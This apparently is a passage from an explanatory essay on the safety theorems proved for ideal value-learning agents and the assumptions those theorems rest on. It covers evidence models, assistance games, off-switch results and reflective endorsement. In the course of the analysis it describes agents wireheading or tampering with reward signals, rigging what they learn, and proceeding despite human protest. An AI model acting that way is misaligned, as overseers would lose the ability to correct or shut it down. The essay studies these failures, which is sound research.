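# Safety guarantees for ideal value learners and for agents actually built

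## Value-learning agents and the results proved about them

A value-learning agent is an artificial agent that starts out uncertain about which utility function, or numerical scoring of outcomes, is the right one. It treats its observations as evidence about this and acts to score well on average across the candidates it still considers. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people want. Alignment theorists have proved several reassuring results about such agents, for instance that under certain conditions they will let a person switch them off. Most of the proofs assume that the agent interprets its evidence correctly, so that what people do and say leads it towards their reflectively endorsed utility, the utility function that would represent what they want after adequate information and reflection, if such a function exists. Anyone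 who wants to apply the theorems to an agent that has actually been built needs to know what this assumption requires.

### Utility and probability

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it compares actions by their expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability.

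Suppose a man is making a hot drink for a new colleague and doesn't know what she likes. If she is a tea drinker, tea is worth 10 to her and coffee 2. If she is a coffee drinker, coffee is worth 10 and tea 0. About six in ten people in the office drink tea, so he starts with a probability of 0.6 that she is a tea drinker and 0.4 that she is a coffee drinker. These probabilities are his prior. Tea then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and coffee has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so he makes tea.

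Then he notices a used coffee cup on her desk. To learn from it, he needs the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of finding such a cup under each hypothesis, say 0.6 if she drinks coffee and 0.1 if she drinks tea. Bayesian updating multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. Here the products are 0.24 for coffee and 0.06 for tea, which rescale to posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Coffee now has an expected utility of 8.4 against 2 for tea, so he switches to coffee.

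He supplied the likelihoods himself rather than getting them from the cup. If the desk's previous occupant left the cup there and he never considered that possibility, he can do all the arithmetic correctly and still bring the wrong drink.

### From fixed objectives to learned ones

The older way to build a goal-directed machine is to write the goal down. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote him and add a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. That reward function looked sensible to its designer, but the robot does best by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

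*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a choice between two unsatisfactory designs. In reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a reward signal sent by an outside evaluator. This agent is easy to direct because the evaluator only has to reward what she likes. But a sufficiently capable chess agent could notice that tampering with its own reward sensor yields more reward than winning at chess, a failure known as wireheading. The alternative is to give the agent a utility function over states of the world, such as positions on the board. That agent gains nothing from a false sensor reading, but someone must write the function in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world, which in a neural network may be opaque to its designers. It is also hard to know how to start writing such a function for a goal like making people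 happy.

Value learning tries to combine the strengths of both designs. The agent cares about the state of the world, as the second agent does, but learns from experience what to care about, so nobody has to write the whole utility function in advance. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) compares the proposal to the way children learn values as they grow up.

### Dewey's value learner

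The standard definition comes from Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Instead of one utility function, the designers give the agent a pool of candidates, together with a rule that says how probable each candidate is in the light of everything that has happened. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's choice at step *k* is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<k},a)\;\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

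The symbols mean the following:

- $h_{<k}$ is the interaction history so far: every action the agent has taken and every observation it has received.
- $a$ is an action it could take now, and $h$ is one complete history that might result, running to the end of the agent's planning horizon.
- $P_1(h\mid h_{<k},a)$ is the probability of that complete history, given the past and the action. It is the agent's forecast of the world.
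- $\mathcal{U}$ is the pool of candidate utility functions, $U$ is one of them, and $U(h)$ is the score which that candidate gives to the history.
- $P_2(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function if $h$ is what happens.
- $\arg\max_a$ picks the action for which the whole sum is largest.

The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for one possible future, weighting each candidate by its probability given that future. The outer sum averages these results over futures. No real machine could run through every possible future, so the formula serves as an ideal to reason about.

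The agent has a reason to ask questions because it weighs the candidates by how probable they *would be* at the end of each history. Suppose the man with the kettle, before he has seen the cup, can ask his colleague what she likes, and asking lowers his score by 1. Once he has asked, he will bring the right drink whichever it is, so the plan scores 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 6 for making tea without asking. If he scored the plan by his present probabilities alone, asking would seem only to lower his score by 1.

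Everything specific to human values is in $P_2$, which Dewey's definition requires the designers to supply. He writes that his agents can learn any initially unknown utility function "so long as we provide them with an idea of ..." about it. Everitt and Hutter compare types of agent by what the designer has to specify, and for value learning they list the same term, the probability of a utility function given an observation.

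In the Bayesian case, $P_2(U\mid h)$ is proportional to the prior probability of $U$ times the likelihood of the history if $U$ is right. The candidates, the prior and the likelihoods together make up the agent's **evidence model**. The designer must specify the likelihoods, because the agent can't learn them as it learns the laws of physics, at least from within the model. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent never observes the intended reward function or the rewards it would give, so it has no cases in which to check its interpretations of the evidence against the right answer.

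The inner sum assigns a number to each history, so it is a single function of histories, $V(h)$. Dewey's agent maximises the expected value of $V$, and $V$ never changes. Mathematically, then, a value learner is an agent with a fixed objective that its designers have specified indirectly, through the evidence model. If they supplied an evidence model that treated share prices as evidence of what people value, the agent would still fit the definition, and it would pursue whatever values it inferred from those prices.

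### Steering what one learns

An agent that scores each future by the utility functions that would seem right in that future may come to prefer futures in which easily satisfied utility functions seem right. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The child would get a reward of 10 under the banker reward function but only 1 under the doctor one, because banking is easier to do well at. If the child knows that its mother will answer "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

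Now suppose the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on what. Asking either parent reveals an answer that was already settled. This process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends on the environment alone and the agent can only discover it. A process can also be unriggable but still influenceable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The child can't shift the result on average, so the process is unriggable, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.

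Everitt and Hutter illustrate the underlying requirement with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk in there, but seeing the milk should. An agent that corrupts its own evidence is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of his eyes. Bayesian updating meets the requirement automatically if the evidence model agrees with the agent's forecasts of its observations. Dewey's formula alone does not ensure that they agree.

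### Assistance games

Dewey does not specify where the evidence comes from. The most developed answer is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). At each step, a human and a robot act in the same world, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over its possible values. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

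Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is named to distinguish it from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act, assumes the behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and infers the reward function behind it. A robot that adopted this reward function as its own would watch people drink coffee in the morning and come to want coffee itself. In the cooperative version, also called an assistance game, the robot's aim is always to get the human what she wants.

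Sharing a reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items in total. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that starts with no idea of θ and sees two paperclips will infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total of about 47.8. If she instead gives up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

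Here the likelihood in the evidence model is the human's policy, which gives the probability that she would act in this way if θ had this value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind assistance games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The third principle requires the designer to describe how people's behaviour depends on what they value, which is hard to do correctly. Even in the stationery example, the message works only because the robot and the human agree on what making one of each would mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that their optimal pair of policies is the best the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, and that a real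 implementation would have to handle coordination failures.

### Deference, corrigibility and what theorists have proved

Deference means letting a human decide whether the agent acts or shuts down, when the agent could prevent it. It concerns a single choice, and a value learner may defer only because it expects the human's decision to be informative. Corrigibility is broader and more lasting: the agent accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, manipulating or evading them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent shuts down when asked. It does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and it does not try to get the button pressed. Any successors or sub-agents it builds also respect shutdown commands. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal, which rules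 out an agent that never does anything. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still links value learning to these properties. It extends the agent's uncertainty from a person's preferences to her condition and her interpretation of the situation, and requires the agent to preserve the channels through which she can correct, redirect or stop it.

The safety theorems about these agents mostly concern deference, benefit to the human, or tampering with the learning signal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known result on deference, that a robot never does worse by letting a human switch it off if it is unsure how good its plan is for her and assumes she is rational. On benefit, Nayebi reports a 2023 theorem of Carey and Everitt that the human does not lose in expectation if the agent obeys shutdown, she orders it whenever she expects the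 agent's action to turn out worse than stopping, and stopping does no harm on average. Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit guarantees the other, since an agent may meet the shutdown conditions for a single decision and still do harm on average, or do good while violating them. On tampering, Everitt and Hutter show that suitably restricting a value learner's actions removes its incentive to corrupt the reward signal it learns from. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions about how user data enters the agent's world, an agent that learns the intended reward function directly has no reason to influence that data except to make it more informative. They point out that such an agent might still forcefully interrogate the user.

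## What a guarantee about a design says and what it leaves open

Each of these theorems is conditional. Carey and Everitt's result about benefit to the human, for instance, holds if the agent obeys shutdown orders, the human gives them at the right times, and the environment is one where stopping does no harm on average.

Most safety theorems about value learners have roughly this shape, with premises of these kinds followed by a claim about behaviour. A **conditional guarantee** is a proved statement that any agent meeting certain premises behaves in a certain way. In symbols, for every agent *A*, human *H* and environment *E*,

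$$P_A(A)\wedge P_H(H)\wedge P_E(E)\;\Rightarrow\;B(A,H,E)$$

where $P_A$, $P_H$ and $P_E$ are the premises about each of them and $B$ is the good behaviour. The proof establishes the arrow. It does not establish that any actual agent, person or place satisfies what stands to the left of it.

Someone who wants to know whether the robot in a particular warehouse is safe therefore also needs the **instantiation claim** that this robot, its operator and this warehouse meet the theorem's premises. Engineers would have to check, mostly through tests and observation, whether the robot stops when told to, whether the operator notices trouble in time, and whether a sudden stop could drop a pallet on someone. If any premise fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to this robot, which may be safe or dangerous for other reasons.

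Premises about the environment can fail in ways that nobody thought to list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2015) recounts a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design had none of the capacitors that human engineers rely on. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had simulated the board with every feature they considered relevant, they would have left out radio reception, and neither tests nor a proof about the simulated board would have revealed the problem.

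Premises also differ in how hard they are to establish. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, does not dispute the proof of the off-switch theorem but objects to its assumption that the agent has the correct posterior over the human's reward parameter θ. In practice, this requires a prior and a reward function free of serious errors, but people want a shutdown button for when something else has already gone wrong. Carey would prefer a guarantee that needs far fewer assumptions, ideally only about one small shutdown module that engineers could verify, and that holds even if the rest of the system contains large mistakes.

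### One decision rule and three readings of a protest

Much of what a guarantee assumes about a value learner concerns its evidence model, and a small example shows how much the guarantee depends on that model.

Suppose an agent has a plan that is worth +10 if humans endorse it and −20 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent starts with a probability of 0.8 that humans endorse the plan, so acting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. People protest just before the agent acts.

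The agent's response to a protest depends on how likely it thinks a protest would be if humans endorsed the plan and if they didn't. Suppose its evidence model puts these probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.08 and 0.18, so the probability of endorsement falls to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Acting is now worth about −10.8, so the agent stops.

With likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.5, the protest carries no information, so the probability of endorsement stays at 0.8. Acting is still worth +4, and the agent goes ahead. With likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent treats the protest as evidence of endorsement. The probability rises to about 0.97, acting is worth about +9.2, and the agent goes ahead more confidently than it would have without the protest.

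| Probability of protest if humans endorse the plan | Probability of protest if they do not | What the agent does after a protest | What it does if nobody protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Stops (acting worth −10.8) | Acts (+9.2) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Acts (+4) | Acts (+4) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Acts (+9.2) | Stops (−10.8) |

The agent that reads protest as a bluff would have called the plan off if everyone had stayed quiet.

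None of these readings is absurd. A guest who turns down a second helping may just be being polite. A company that announces a new runway will probably face a protest whether or not most people in the region want the runway. The right reading depends on the people and the occasion, and the agent can't determine it by arithmetic.

More protests won't settle the question either. If the agent treats each new protest as independent evidence, then under the bluff reading each one multiplies the odds of endorsement by nine. After a second protest, the agent is over 99% sure of endorsement.

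Even an agent that correctly treats the protest as evidence against its plan may act. In this example, the agent prefers acting to stopping as long as it gives human endorsement of the plan a probability above two thirds. If that probability starts at 0.8, a protest brings it below two thirds only if the agent considers protest more than twice as likely when humans reject the plan as when they endorse it. If the agent instead puts the probability of protest at 0.6 when they reject the plan and 0.4 when they endorse it, the protest lowers the probability of endorsement to about 0.73, and the agent acts anyway.

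All of these agents fit Dewey's definition. They have the same two candidate utility functions and the same prior over them, and each maximises expected utility. We need to specify the likelihoods before we can say whether a value learner stops when people object.

### Four faulty inferences

The simplest way to misuse a conditional guarantee is to drop its premises. The off-switch theorem requires the agent to be uncertain about human values, but it also requires the human's decision to be informative and the agent to interpret it correctly. Uncertainty alone does not guarantee that an agent will let people switch it off. The agents in the protest example are all uncertain about human values, and most of them carry on regardless. Similarly, the claim that inverse reinforcement learning "learns what people value" depends on the assumption, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of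 Human Values* (2025) restates, that people act effectively to get what they want.

A proof that one design has a property doesn't show that every agent called a value learner has it. The agent with likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.9 proves only that some possible value learners stop when people protest. Generalizing is even riskier because researchers have used the label for machines that work quite differently. Armstrong notes that one could model value learning as a probability distribution over values, which the agent updates as information comes in, or as a series of separate agents, each with its own values, that replace one another. A theorem about Bayesian updating applies to the first model, but extending it to the second requires further argument. Readers can't tell whether a particular theorem covers a company's product just from an announcement that it learns users' preferences.

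It is also a mistake to infer that an agent is moved by what humans want because it could work out what they want. A confidence trickster understands his victims' hopes very well and uses that knowledge against them. The formal version is an agent that chooses by

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_h P_1(h\mid h_{<k},a)\,U_0(h)$$

where $U_0$ is one fixed utility function that has nothing to do with people's wishes. The forecast $P_1$ may contain excellent information about what people want, since their wants affect what they do. The agent uses this information to predict them, and then ranks the outcomes by $U_0$. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects that "business as usual" progress in AI will probably produce systems that predict human behaviour fairly well. If he is right, the ability will arrive whether or not anyone solves the problem of making a machine care about the answer.

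In Carey's example, a single wrong sign causes the gap. A robot can choose a risky action worth 2 − 52θ to the human or a safe one worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programming error has given the robot the formula 2 + 52θ. This formula values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ. Even if it is certain, correctly, that θ is 1, it still chooses the action worth −50 to the human.

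The last of these mistakes is to treat what is best by the agent's own beliefs as best in fact. In the protest example, suppose the prior of 0.8 is accurate and people protest with probability 0.1 if they endorse the plan and 0.9 if they don't. An agent with these likelihoods acts only when nobody protests, and averages 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 6.8. The agent that reads protests as bluff acts only when people protest, and averages 0.08 × 10 − 0.18 × 20 = −2.8. Yet it too would have predicted an average of 6.8, because it used its own likelihoods. It would have done better to ignore the humans altogether, which yields 4.

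Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that experience need not correct an agent like this, even when the agent has unlimited computing power and considers every computable environment possible. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives each of these environments a prior probability and takes the actions that maximise its expected reward, with rewards between 0 and 1.

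Leike and Hutter start with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, however foolish. They then describe an environment that looks normal as long as the agent keeps to the rule, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. The prior gives this environment, say, 99% of the weight and spreads the remaining 1% over everything else. While the agent obeys the rule, the punishing environment and the normal mixture of possibilities predict exactly the same observations, so the probability stays at 99%. The agent therefore estimates that departing from the rule can't be worth more than about 0.01. If it expects more than that from keeping to the rule, it keeps to it. There may be no punishment, but the agent never finds out because it never departs from the rule. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

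The problem here is that AIXI has no reason to run the experiment that would correct its beliefs. This happens even though realisability holds, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and notes that adding exploration can ease it, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

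Leike and Hutter also show that a proved optimality property may exclude very little. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But among all computable environments, *every* policy is Pareto optimal, including the policy of doing the same thing for ever. The original theorem is correct, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. It is worth checking whether a clearly bad agent would also satisfy a safety theorem.

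### Why theorists idealise

Alignment theorists study agents with limitless computing power and perfect evidence partly to separate problems that would otherwise arise together. MIRI chooses its research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Its example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody disputes what diamond is, and the machine has all the computing power it could need, yet in 2015 MIRI's researchers did not know how to write the program. Brute-force learning would give the machine a model of the world that accurately predicted sensor readings, but the model would be opaque, with no way to look inside and count the carbon atoms. The example shows that connecting a goal to a model of the world is difficult even when human values and hardware limits are set aside.

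Christiano applies the same method to human values. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes the machine has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. The remaining difficulty is to identify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and he calls the model of these mistakes "the main affair". Predicting the person's behaviour more accurately does not help, since a perfect prediction reproduces the mistakes too. *Problem relaxation as a tactic* generalises this approach, recommending that one remove constraints from a problem until one can make some progress on it but still finds it slightly confusing.

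Theorists also want to know what a method would achieve with unlimited data and computation. Ambitious value learning is the clearest case. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour that captures what humans care about, so that an AI maximising it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Imitation could at best match human performance. Shah presents ambitious value learning as a possible answer to what he calls the specification problem, the problem of *defining* the behaviour we want from an AI system, which is separate from the problem of computing that behaviour on a real machine.

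He assumes "by fiat" that the AI maximises an explicit utility function. He also assumes that the data can include what a person would do in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led up to it. Without assumptions this strong, he writes, ambitious value learning would not be enough for safety. These assumptions let a theorist ignore the possibility that the machine acts before its estimate of the utility function has settled, that the learned function stops being valid in new circumstances, or that the learning process gets stuck on a poor solution. Failures of approximation like these concern the instantiation claim, and work on the ideal definition cannot remove them.

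Shah says in the discussion below his essay that he expects to argue against ambitious value learning as a goal. Ideal cases can also be used this way, to test whether a plan fails even with every advantage. If it does, there is no need to debate how much computing power a real system would have. A fully specified ideal agent also makes criticism harder to evade. According to *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on this style of research, AIXI was a turning point for alignment theory partly because nobody could answer "I didn't mean that" when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel.

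Both this essay and MIRI's defend the practice with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move in chess necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. No computer could run it, and when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it used shortcuts that Shannon's perfect player doesn't need. But Shannon knew what a chess program had to compute, and someone in Poe's position could not have started writing one without that knowledge.

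The comparison is encouraging for alignment theory only if the theory's ideal agents are like Shannon's program. *Unbounded analysis* warns of a kind of idealisation that is not like it. For example, a theorist might propose that a chess program should evaluate "the ideal goodness of each move", give this quantity a Greek letter, and prove things about a player who knows its value. The paper would look rigorous, but a programmer trying to implement the proposal could write only the code that displays the board and accepts moves. She would have nothing to write for the part that determines goodness.

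Dewey's formula for a value learner leaves the evidence model to the designers. With an infinitely large computer, a programmer could compute the formula's forecast by AIXI's method, which considers every computable environment and weights them by simplicity, but she would still have to supply the evidence model herself. The formula is a useful account of how an agent should act once it has an evidence model. It doesn't solve the problem of learning human values, because the part that would bring those values in is missing. Assistance games raise the same problem when someone applies the mathematics to an actual person and has to say what θ is for her.

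Theorems about θ can still be useful, because they can show what follows from having a good evidence model before anyone knows how to build one, and that may be a reason to try. But readers would be mistaken to take such a theorem as a sign that the evidence model is a minor detail.

### When failure in the ideal case carries over

*Unbounded analysis* gives the basic argument for taking failures in the ideal case seriously. If you can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, you can't solve it with a real computer. This holds as long as the ideal case only adds options. Any program that runs on a laptop also runs on an infinite computer, so if no program can solve the problem on the infinite computer, none can solve it on the laptop.

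The failure of one particular ideal agent is not always a reliable guide to how weaker agents will behave. AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tests its fear of punishment because it calculates that testing isn't worthwhile. A cruder agent that sometimes acts at random might test it by accident and learn that the fear is unfounded. An agent may also have the same incentive as AIXI to tamper with its reward channel but not know how. That protects people only while the agent stays weak, so the ideal case is more informative about agents whose abilities are growing.

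Some idealisations change the situation as well as removing limits. *Unbounded analysis* distinguishes unlimited computing power from set-ups that are unrealistic in other ways, such as those where the agent knows its environment perfectly or interacts with the world only through its sensors and motors. A failure in an unrealistic set-up might be an artefact of that set-up. The essay's example is the problem of how an agent could justifiably build a successor that shares its goals. Researchers have studied this with agents that reason by formal logic, and the essay acknowledges that part of the difficulty might come from the logic and disappear for agents that reason with probabilities.

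Christiano's problem passes this test for one class of methods. A complete table of a person's behaviour includes all the data that any sample of it could, so if no method can extract her values from the table, none can extract them from a sample. Such a result would not rule out methods that use something other than behaviour or that start with substantial assumptions about how people make mistakes.

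Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, prove a result of this kind. They also assume that the observer knows perfectly how the person behaves. They model the person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, and they prove that *any* reward function is compatible with it. Their one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

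The readings of the protest correspond to different planners. Likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.5 fit a planner that is indifferent to the reward function, 0.1 and 0.9 fit someone who is more or less rational and protests against what she dislikes, and 0.9 and 0.1 fit a planner that works against its own reward function. If a rational person who wants something and an anti-rational person who wants the opposite behave identically, observation won't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, because the strange pairs of planner and reward function are often among the simplest. They also prove that any policy the observer chooses on the person's behalf has a worst-case regret of at least half the greatest shortfall that any policy could have. Worst-case regret is the most a policy could fall short of the best policy, over all the reward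 functions that fit her behaviour.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows nothing about the planner beyond what the behaviour reveals, so it does not show that nobody can learn what people want by watching them. Because impossibility results have premises too, applying them to a real system requires an instantiation claim, just as applying a guarantee does. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss experiments by Evans and colleagues in which a program watched simulated agents choose between vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. The program considered six planners, including noisily rational agents and agents that a nearby doughnut shop could divert from their long-term plans. It inferred the planner and part of the reward function with decent success. Armstrong and Mindermann find this unsurprising, because the list already excluded every anti-rational planner. They conclude that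 designers must build in what they call normative assumptions, which are substantial assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation could supply. Value learning therefore remains possible, but the resulting agent's behaviour depends on whether those assumptions are right.

Other impossibility theorems also depend on assumptions that may not hold. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley discusses several theorems from ethics that apply when someone pursues independent objectives that can't be reduced to one another. He takes them as a reason not to give an advanced AI a utility function, but someone who believes that all objectives can be weighed on one scale would instead reject the premise that they are irreducible. Elliott Thornley's theorems about agents that resist shutdown apply only to agents whose preferences meet certain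 conditions, so a designer can look for a useful agent whose preferences violate one of those conditions.

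## What it would mean for humans to endorse a utility function on reflection

An assumption about what a person values can be correct only if there is a fact about what she values. In theorems about value learners, that fact is given by the utility function she would endorse on reflection. The proofs usually represent this function with a single symbol, such as θ or *U*, which hides several assumptions about how real people think.

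### One traveller, four answers

Peter Railton, in his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick and also dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk would upset his stomach further, but plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better.

With a few added details, the story illustrates four senses of what Lonnie wants. His host offers him a drink, and out of politeness he asks for the local coffee, which is his stated preference. When the host leaves, Lonnie buys milk at the counter. This is his revealed preference, the one his choices show. If he had stopped to think, he would have decided to have nothing until his stomach settled. That is his present considered judgement, the best conclusion he can draw from what he currently believes. If he also knew that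 he was dehydrated, he would want water, which is what he would endorse after learning more and reflecting.

The theorems require the utility function that a person would endorse on reflection. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if she wants to only because she falsely believes that smoking hardly affects her health. If the AI's target is the utility function she would endorse on reflection, her present wish for cigarettes isn't enough to decide whether it should help, although on reflection she might still want the freedom to make her own mistakes.

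### Ideal advisors

Philosophers have tried to define the fourth answer precisely. Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no errors in working out how to get what he wants. We then ask A+ what he would want himself to want if he were in A's place, rather than what he wants for himself, because the two have different needs. In an essay updated in 2013, crazy88 (a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong) and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and so has reason to look up when it starts, while her fully informed counterpart already knows and has no wish to look it up.

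Accounts of this kind are called ideal-advisor theories. In Railton's version, water is good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, which the advisor's wishes reflect, and not because the advisor recommends it. Railton's account also describes what is good *for Lonnie*, whereas a value learner's target has to include what Lonnie wants for other people.

crazy88 and the co-author review four objections to such theories from David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). The advisor's outlook changes over time, so there may be many advisors who disagree. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may spoil a person's ability to judge another. The advisor might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may not be a good guide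 to what it was like, and the process might drive the advisor insane. Finally, an advisor used to near-perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of life after a severe brain injury.

Connie Rosati added two more objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. The first is that a person may not care about what her advisor cares about. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how the person's bluntness hurts her friends, but if the person has no empathy herself, she may not care about the advisor's wishes. The second is that no advisor could compare certain lives impartially. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness takes two different kinds of person, and someone who could be both might lack the character needed to prefer either life.

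Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an advisor to be impossible, and that an advisor who knew only what the person herself could come to know might avoid Rosati's objections. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's analysis either has difficulty explaining why the advisor's wishes should have authority over us or becomes circular.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of the idea in AI alignment is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. The AI should then act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

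Knowing more is the simplest part. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, then in one sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. Being more the person one wished to be is harder. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that he is protecting others. He is really acting out of hatred, although he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This favors one part of Fred over another. Carlsmith (2021) asks in *On the limits of idealized values* why desires about our desires should always win such conflicts, since they too are just desires.

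A comment below the essay by crazy88 and the co-author describes how a machine might extrapolate a person's volition. It would first build a model that predicts the person's decisions. If he mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that he will drink it. But if the machine can separate the beliefs in the model from the values, it can replace those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and run the model again. The model then predicts that he would choose water. The comment concedes that an accurate model of a human would be very messy and that extracting consistent advice from it would not be simple.

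Yudkowsky allows that extrapolation may fail. He uses "spread" for cases where the result is unpredictable or random, "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should wait, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. He intends the procedure only as a starting point, which the AI would replace if it found that people would prefer another.

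### Whether reflection settles

Theorems about value learners assume much that Yudkowsky leaves open. A way of reflecting fixes what a person learns, in what order, and how she resolves conflicts among her desires. To speak of *the* human reflectively endorsed utility function, we have to assume that her reflection would arrive at some set of values, that every acceptable way of reflecting would lead to the same values, and that a utility function can represent them. If the function is meant to represent humanity as a whole, we also have to assume that the values different people reach can be combined into one function.

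Reflection may never end. Yudkowsky's example of muddle is a person who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. More thought may resolve this, but it may also keep him switching between the same views. Carlsmith worries more generally that any stopping point looks arbitrary. If someone defines his values as what ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years, one could ask why not a hundred copies or a billion years, and whether someone should check each step again.

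It is easy to make reflection stop. A person could close her mind early and remain ignorant but stable for the rest of her life. The theorist therefore needs a process that stops for good reasons, and has to say what those reasons are.

### Whether it settles in one place

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now sees this as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would see it as an insight. Suppose also that her final values depend on the order of her experiences. If she first spends a year caring for a sick friend, the novel has no effect on her, but if she reads the novel first, she resents the year and learns nothing from it.

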